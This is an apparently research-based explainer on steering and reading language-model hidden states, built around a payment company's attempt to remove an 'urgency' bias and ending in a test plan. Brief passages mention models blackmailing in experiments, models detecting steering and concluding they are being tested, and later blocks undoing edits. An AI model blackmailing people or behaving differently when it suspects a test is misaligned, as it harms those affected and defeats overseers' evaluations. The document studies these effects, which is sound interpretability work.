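According to the linear representation hypothesis, a vector's direction gives the concept and its length gives the intensity. Hewitt used gradient descent to build counterexamples in common language models. He trained one vector to steer a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four lengths. One task was to make the answer negative in tone. If length meant intensity, a longer vector should make the answer more negative instead of switching the model to another task.

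In his other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task. Their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have produced both of the original behaviours.

Ordinary neurons are capable of this. Suppose that x is the length of the added vector and that three neurons in a later block contribute

response = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

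The response is 0 up to a length of 1, rises to 1 at a length of 2, and is back at 0 from a length of 3. Other neurons could respond to other ranges in the same way. This is only an illustration, and Hewitt doesn't claim his vectors work like this.

One objection is that Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for an unusual point that ordinary text never reaches, and what happens there may tell us little about how the model represents sentiment. Hewitt expects this objection but sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a trained vector, because averages in spaces with so many dimensions are strange objects too, and trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his vectors, and he accepts that such a definition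 may exist. He also accepts that some directions may really be linear, but he objects to treating linearity as a fact to build on.

His reply is only partly convincing. Training optimises the vectors for steering, so the fact that they steer better doesn't make them more natural. A difference of means also connects the calm average to the urgent one, and real emails lie near both, whereas a trained vector need not connect two such places. A vector could therefore be called natural over some range of lengths if the edited hidden states resembled those that the model reaches on ordinary text. To find out whether this definition would exclude Hewitt's vectors, somebody would have to check what lies at each of the four lengths.

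On this view, the company can have some confidence in v at strengths between 0 and 1, where adding or subtracting it moves hidden states between calm and urgent. It should have much less confidence at a strength of 3, or when it subtracts v from an email that was already calm. The affine edit usually avoids this problem. The company also can't assume that an urgency edit and a gender edit will still work when it combines them.

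However, a vector can keep its meaning even when its effect on behaviour reverses. When adding more of the "angry" vector reduced blackmail in the experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, the anger itself had probably kept increasing.

Hewitt's experiments test what a model does when someone adds a vector, and he agrees that linear probes work well, so none of this shows that projection scores are wrong.

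### Reading without control, and control without reading

A direction can separate urgent from calm emails perfectly even if subtracting it has no effect on the model's decisions. This would happen if the model stored urgency only in an entry of the hidden state that later blocks don't use.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model's answers correct more often, using a model that runs the same blocks repeatedly. It tested seven ways of choosing the direction, including a linear probe's weights, the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained add-ons. None of them consistently raised the success rate on new questions. The edits did change the text, with effects that lasted about 32 tokens, so the failure wasn't due to a bug that left the model unedited. One add-on scored better during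 training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

Correctness may be an unusually hard case. A model can represent that it is likely to be wrong without representing the right answer, and pushing it towards "correct" doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Urgency doesn't have this problem. But *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering towards them, found a similar gap between the two tasks over a wide range of concepts. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, while prompting was better at producing it than every method that edits hidden states.

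Later blocks can also undo an edit. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B toward the political right, asked it about the social impact of taxing the rich to help the poor, and read off the most likely next word at each block. That word was "negative" until the last two blocks, where it became "subject", probably the start of an answer calling the question subjective. The earlier blocks alone would have suggested that the edit had worked.

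#### Vectors that steer but can't be read

Nadaf studied the opposite case with function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. To compute one, he subtracted the average hidden state after prompts without examples from the average after prompts with 15 worked examples. He expected steering to fail wherever the answer couldn't be read from the hidden states. To read the answer, he applied the model's final word-prediction step to the hidden state at every block and checked whether the right token was among the top ten.

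He tested 12 tasks on each of six models (72 combinations) and counted steering or reading as successful if it worked more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in a Llama model without chat training, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the answer was readable at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf then trained small nonlinear networks to find the answers, and trained matching networks on shuffled answers to check that the first set wasn't just learning which answers are common. The nonlinear networks recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering had worked without a readable answer, but nothing he tried recovered it in the other five.

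This result is weaker evidence about concept vectors than it seems. Nadaf looked for the answer ("Paris"), not the attribute (the task of naming capitals), in an unsteered model whose prompt contained no examples. Such a model might not be computing the capital. The function vector is a difference of means between prompts with and without examples, so projecting onto it would probably separate the two kinds of prompt very well.

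Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared in the first five generated tokens, whereas the readout counted it only as the next token. When Nadaf repeated the readout on the steered Llama model, the correct capital was among the top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time. The readout at the last block is the model's own prediction of the next token, so most of the correct answers must have come at least one token later.

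Still, the study gives the company reason to be careful. Projection removal sets every urgency score to zero, so the score can't be used to detect any influence that remains. Nadaf also cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can change a model's behaviour through "dormant pathways", which are disconnected from where the information appears to be. In that case, a successful edit would not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

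### Tools that show what a direction responds to

The easiest way to find out what a vector responds to is to score a large collection of texts and read the highest-scoring ones. If the company's vector represents rudeness as well as urgency, some of the top emails may be rude but not urgent. But the collection might not contain any text that reveals the problem. Two tools from 2026 use a language model to interpret the vector instead.

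#### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder turns a hidden state into an English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

1. The verbalizer receives the hidden state in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
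2. The reconstructor, which has only the blocks up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make smaller errors.

This goal doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

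The descriptions often contained false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were right more often than specific claims, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to a "mouse" or "house" ending about half the time.

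Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the hidden state, not that the description is true. They say that steering with edited descriptions shows that the state affects the output, but not what the state is. For instance, a description might say that the model believes it is being tested. Making the prompt more realistic reduces such descriptions, but this would also happen if the state merely represented how artificial the prompt looks. The payment company would face the same problem with a description that mentions "an urgent request", because the state might represent urgency or only the wording that usually goes with it.

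#### Texts that activate the vector

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write texts that match a given direction. They insert the direction into a copy of the model, which then writes a short text. They run that text through the original model, and the reward is the highest cosine between the direction and any of the resulting hidden states. Unlike a description of the direction, the text can be checked by anyone who runs it through the original model and computes the same cosine.

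The method was tested on difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from the *AXBENCH* dataset, using one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model read eight texts for each vector and had to pick the right concept out of ten.

| What the judge read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Real texts about the concept | 99.4% |
| Generated texts | 95.8% |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% |
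| Best matches from 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% |

The difference between generated texts and descriptions is within the margin of error, but both did much better than searching the web text. These results are good evidence that difference-of-means vectors usually contain the concept they are named after, but they don't show that the vectors contain nothing else. A vector made of urgency and some rudeness would still count as correct if the judge picked "urgency" from a list that didn't include the mixture.

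The generated texts also have little variety, because the training rewards the single best match. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from such texts, the descriptions covered only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a corpus. So the generator might write eight polite emails with deadlines even if insults also score highly. It also failed to activate 29% of features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features for topics. If the company's vector partly represented the layout of an email, the generator could easily miss that.

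Both tools accept any direction, so the company could look for impurities more directly. For example, it could subtract the unit vector of its difference of means from that of its linear probe and interpret the remainder. If the remainder produced texts full of exclamation marks, that would explain why the two methods disagree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several popular open models, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues released their text generator for the Qwen model. For any other model, the company would have to train a tool itself, so it would be more sensible to start by reading its own highest-scoring emails.

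## How evenly the method works and which tests to run

An edit can shift a model's answers in the intended direction on average while shifting many individual answers the other way. The payment company could reduce the average effect of urgency while unknowingly increasing it for some suppliers.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this for individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they computed a vector as a difference of means from the hidden states at the answer letter. They added it at one block in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where negative strengths subtract the vector.

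For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line to this difference against the vector's strength and called the slope steerability. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the trait less likely. An average slope of 2 could come from 100 questions that all have a slope of 2, or from 75 with a slope of 3 and 25 with a slope of −1.

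Every set contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half of the questions had them. A vector unrelated to the trait would produce negative slopes on about half of the questions, so a share near 50% suggests that the vector doesn't work at all.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the trait, but some sets were still easier to steer when the trait's answer was "B", and others when it was "A" or "Yes". Balancing the examples doesn't correct this, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to the vector. The company should therefore ask half of its test questions as "approve or refuse" and half as "refuse or approve", and report the results for each half separately.

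They also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Sets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average. The vectors tended to transfer worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually want a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

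*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B with 36 sets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts that produced the vectors didn't solve the problem. The overall share of answers that moved the wrong way was between 29% and 43%, depending on the type of prompt.

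Both studies added a fixed vector and looked at multiple-choice answers. Nobody has published the same analysis for the affine edit, which might work more evenly because it adjusts the size of the change for each input.

### Two warning signs in the hidden states

Braun looked for properties of the contrast pairs that predict how well a vector will steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the vector v. In the invented data, the differences are (3, 4, −2) and (3, 4, 2), and v is (3, 4, 0). Both differences have length √29, or about 5.39, so each has the same cosine with v:

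25 / (5.39 × 5) = 0.93

The other predictor is separation along v, which is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The urgent prompts score 6.4 and 7.6, so each is 0.6 from their average of 7. The calm prompts are also 0.6 from theirs:

separation = (7 − 2) / 0.6 = 8.3

Software that estimates the spread from a sample divides by n − 1 instead of n, which would give 5.9. The difference is large because each group has only two prompts.

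Sets with higher agreement and separation had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. The typical pair difference was about twice as long as v in the sets that were easiest to steer and more than four times as long in the hardest sets. In the hardest sets, v is shorter relative to the pair differences because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel out in the average. In the invented data, the ratio is 1.08.

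Some of this relationship may be due to vector length. The pair differences had similar lengths in all sets, so the vectors were longer where the pairs agreed. Braun added each vector at its full length, which shifted the hidden states further for those sets. That could explain the larger effects, though it doesn't obviously explain why fewer answers moved the wrong way.

#### Why the invented figures prove little

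The company should not put much weight on 0.93 and 8.3, since they come from the same four prompts that produced v. Even two perpendicular differences of equal length, which have nothing in common, each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so 0.93 is less impressive than it looks for two pairs. With 200 such differences, the cosine would be only 0.07, so high agreement across 200 pairs would be much better evidence.

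Separation can be misleadingly high even with 200 pairs. Suppose the company split 400 prompts into two groups at random, and the 4,096 entries of each hidden state varied independently and by the same amount. The difference of means would be noise, but the separation along it would be about √(2 × 4,096 / 200), or 6.4, on those prompts and close to zero on new ones. Entries in real models vary together, which reduces this false separation but doesn't eliminate it. The company should compute the separation on pairs it didn't use for v. It can also swap the labels in a random half of the pairs, recompute everything, and see what value chance alone produces.

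#### Evidence from newer models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September 2026, tested such predictors on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Half of each dataset produced the vector and the predictors, and the other half measured steerability. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

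ratio = (length of v)² / (total variance of urgent states + total variance of calm states)

Unlike separation along v, this ratio counts variation in every direction. In the invented data, it is 25 / (2 + 2) = 6.25. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and directional agreement correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The ratio's overall correlation was 0.76, or 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between blocks. More elaborate measures of the shape of the two groups did worse.

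A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability, so a vector with good figures can still fail. The study also didn't check whether steering damaged ordinary text. The company could reasonably use these figures to reject a bad set of pairs before running the more expensive tests on payment decisions, but good figures can't replace those tests.

### Differences between models

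Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77). But they compared only two models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much larger differences when they tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors and the similar task vectors, both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, and counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

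| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 52% |
| Task vectors, best block | 35% |

The last two figures are optimistic because the researchers kept the best result for each combination. The best block also varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues tried to explain this by the models' designs, such as the number of blocks or attention heads, but found no clear pattern.

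These methods differ from subtracting a concept vector, so their percentages don't apply to subtracting urgency. The gap between 20% and 52% still suggests that copying another team's choice of block and strength is risky. If the company replaces its payment model, even with a newer version from the same developer, it should recompute the vector and repeat all the tests.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

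*AXBENCH* is the best-known comparison of steering with its alternatives. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. *AXBENCH* measures detection by the probability that a method scores a text with the concept above one without it.

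| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit of hidden states | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both purposes | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but among the worst for steering. The difference of means steered better, though its score was still only slightly more than a quarter of prompting's.

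The comparison is somewhat unfair to the difference of means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the ones that didn't, in reply to different instructions, so the vector also represents the difference between the two models' writing. Well-matched pairs might have done better, but they would probably not have closed the whole gap.

Later work has narrowed the gap with better methods, mostly trained ones:

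- Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score with sparse autoencoders by using labelled examples to choose and name the features.
- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an edit to mimic what a prompt does inside the model. It beat both prompting and LoRA on two parts of the benchmark, but on one of them its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.
- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026, beat prompting in all three of its models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Prompting still won on *AXBENCH*.

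*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found that editing hidden states matched or beat prompting for the broadest concepts and fell further behind as the concepts became more specific. This may partly explain the *AXBENCH* results, because many of its concepts are narrow topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that a prompt can easily tell a model to mention.

These benchmarks test whether a model can put something into its answer, but the company wants a model to ignore something in its input. People may find it hard to ignore something they have just read, even when told to, and the hiring study suggests that language models do too, since the racial gaps there persisted despite instructions against bias. The company could also combine prompting with steering. *Steer Like the LLM* found that models followed instructions better with both than with prompting alone, although some models'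 text became less coherent.

### Whether a model can counteract an edit

Later blocks can undo some edits to the hidden states, and more capable models may get better at undoing or detecting such edits.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal forum post, argues that steering with single vectors could soon become useless. It describes attempts to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes answer that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the hidden state for "owl" minus the one for "hawk" in the same sentence. Smaller models answered "owl" at strengths that left their performance on five short programming tasks mostly intact. The largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two further questions were tested on the three smaller models, and the usable range of strengths again shrank as the models grew.

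This is very little evidence for such a broad prediction. The vector came from a single contrast pair, and commenters objected that editing more blocks or using a better vector might have worked. In the comments, the author attributes the failure mostly to the difficulty of forcing a specific false fact, since a large model may store facts redundantly across many blocks. This kind of resistance doesn't require the model to be aware of anything.

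The post also mentions that models can weakly detect steering and that training can strengthen this ability, but it reports no experiment on detection. Detection seems a minor concern for a payment model that answers in one word. It would matter more in safety tests, where a model that detected the steering might conclude that it was being tested.

If the company edits only block 20, it can check directly for recovery by recording the urgency scores of both versions of each request at blocks 21 to 40. It must compute the vectors for those blocks with the edit switched on. If the gap between the two versions' scores grows again, later blocks are restoring the information.

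### Four kinds of experiment

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment on a vector, each of which supports a different conclusion.

- Correlation: does the score predict the attribute on new texts? The company would check whether urgent requests score higher than calm ones. A good result doesn't show that the model uses the direction.
- Manipulation: does strengthening or weakening the direction change behaviour, compared with no edit? The company would add v to calm requests and see whether approvals rise. This shows that the direction can affect decisions.
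- Termination: does removing the direction remove the behaviour? The company would apply the affine edit to both versions of each request and see whether the gap in approvals closes. This is evidence that the model needs the direction.
- Recovery: if the attribute is completely absent, does putting back only this direction restore the behaviour? This is evidence that the direction is sufficient.

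A better recovery test starts from the calm version of a request and changes only the urgency score at each token to match the corresponding token in the urgent version. If the company instead removed part of a hidden state and put the same part back, the original behaviour would return whatever the vector represented. Suppose the model approves the calm version 60% of the time and the urgent one 80% of the time. If the altered calm version reaches 72%, the direction accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and the other 8 come from effects outside that direction.

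Zou and colleagues ran the first three kinds of experiment on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model, using directions for how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is. To test manipulation, they cut 250 descriptions off in the middle, had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Logistic regression found the direction with the highest classification accuracy, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Another direction, taken from the difference between two prompts, did well at classification and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference of means did best overall, and a company that ran only one kind of experiment could easily have picked a weaker direction instead.

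### A test plan for urgency

The tests below start with those that could end the project early. The company should run the plan on requests that it didn't use to build the vector or to choose the block and strength.

| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Compare decisions on urgent and calm versions, with no edit | They differ no more than decisions on two calm wordings do, so there is no influence to remove |
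| Add a plain instruction to disregard time pressure | The instruction closes the gap with no more harm than the edit, so the edit isn't needed |
| Correlation: score pairs in new formats | Calm versions often score as high as urgent ones |
| Manipulation: add v to calm requests | Approvals don't change |
| Termination: apply the affine edit to both versions | The gap stays about as wide |
| Make edits of the same size along random vectors | They close the gap as much as the urgency edit does |
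| Make an edit of the same size along an unrelated concept vector | It closes the gap as much |
| Recovery: give calm requests the urgent scores | Little of the gap returns |
| Examine the change in every pair | The gap widens or reverses in many pairs |
| Repeat the edit with new formats and decision prompts | The gap closes only in emails like the original ones |
| Test general ability and other payment decisions | The model gets worse at them |

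The first test compares two calm wordings because any change of wording can change a borderline decision. If "by late autumn" and "before next summer" get different answers in 4% of cases, a 5% difference between urgent and calm versions is weak evidence that urgency matters. The company should use its real decision prompt, with all the details the model normally sees, because prompts that work in a stripped-down test may fail in a realistic one.

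#### Making the control edits equally large

A random vector of the same length as v is a fair control for fixed subtraction, but not for projection removal or the affine edit. Those edits change a hidden state by an amount that depends on its score, and scores along a random direction are usually small and hardly vary. A random edit would then do almost nothing, and the urgency edit would look good by comparison. To make the changes equally large, the company can use the urgency score to set the size and a random unit vector r to set the direction:

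h′ = h − (h · u − c) r

It should repeat this with perhaps 20 random vectors. If several narrow the gap as much as the urgency edit does, the result probably comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with urgency.

Random directions are a weak control because ordinary texts may hardly vary along them and later blocks may respond little to them. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, is a stronger control because the model presumably uses it. The company can replace r with the formality unit vector, after checking that its dot product with u is small. If the formality edit also closes the gap, either the urgency vector isn't specific or both edits push the model towards giving everyone the same answer. The overall approval rate would help distinguish these explanations.

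#### Looking at each pair

The company should record the probability of approval for both versions of every pair, before and after the edit. Each gap below is the urgent version's probability minus the calm version's, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Pairs | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs | 20 | −20 |
| 40 pairs | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 20 | 24 |

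The average gap has disappeared, but urgency now has more influence than before. It hurts 60 of the requests and helps the other 40 even more than it used to. The company should therefore report both the average gap and its average size, ignoring direction. It should also read the pairs that got worse. They may share a feature, such as using a story instead of a deadline, that would show which contrast pairs are missing.

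Testing more pairs lets the company make a stronger claim. If it tests 100 pairs and both requests in every pair get the same decision after the edit, urgency could still change the decision in up to about 3% of similar requests, at the 95% confidence level. With the same result on 1,000 pairs, the limit would be about 0.3%.

#### Checking for harm

A standard test such as MMLU will catch serious damage to the model's general ability, but it is a poor measure of how the model handles payments. The company should also compare the overall approval rate before and after the edit, because one model's interview rate rose sharply after editing in the hiring study.

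The edited model should still make the right payment decision when the answer is known, such as refusing a request with the wrong bank details. It should also be able to say which of two invoices is due first, and to prioritise an invoice due today if the company's rules require that. If it fails to prioritise that invoice, the edit has removed information the company needs, even if every gap in the approval test has closed. The company could then try a weaker edit or apply it only to the approval decision.
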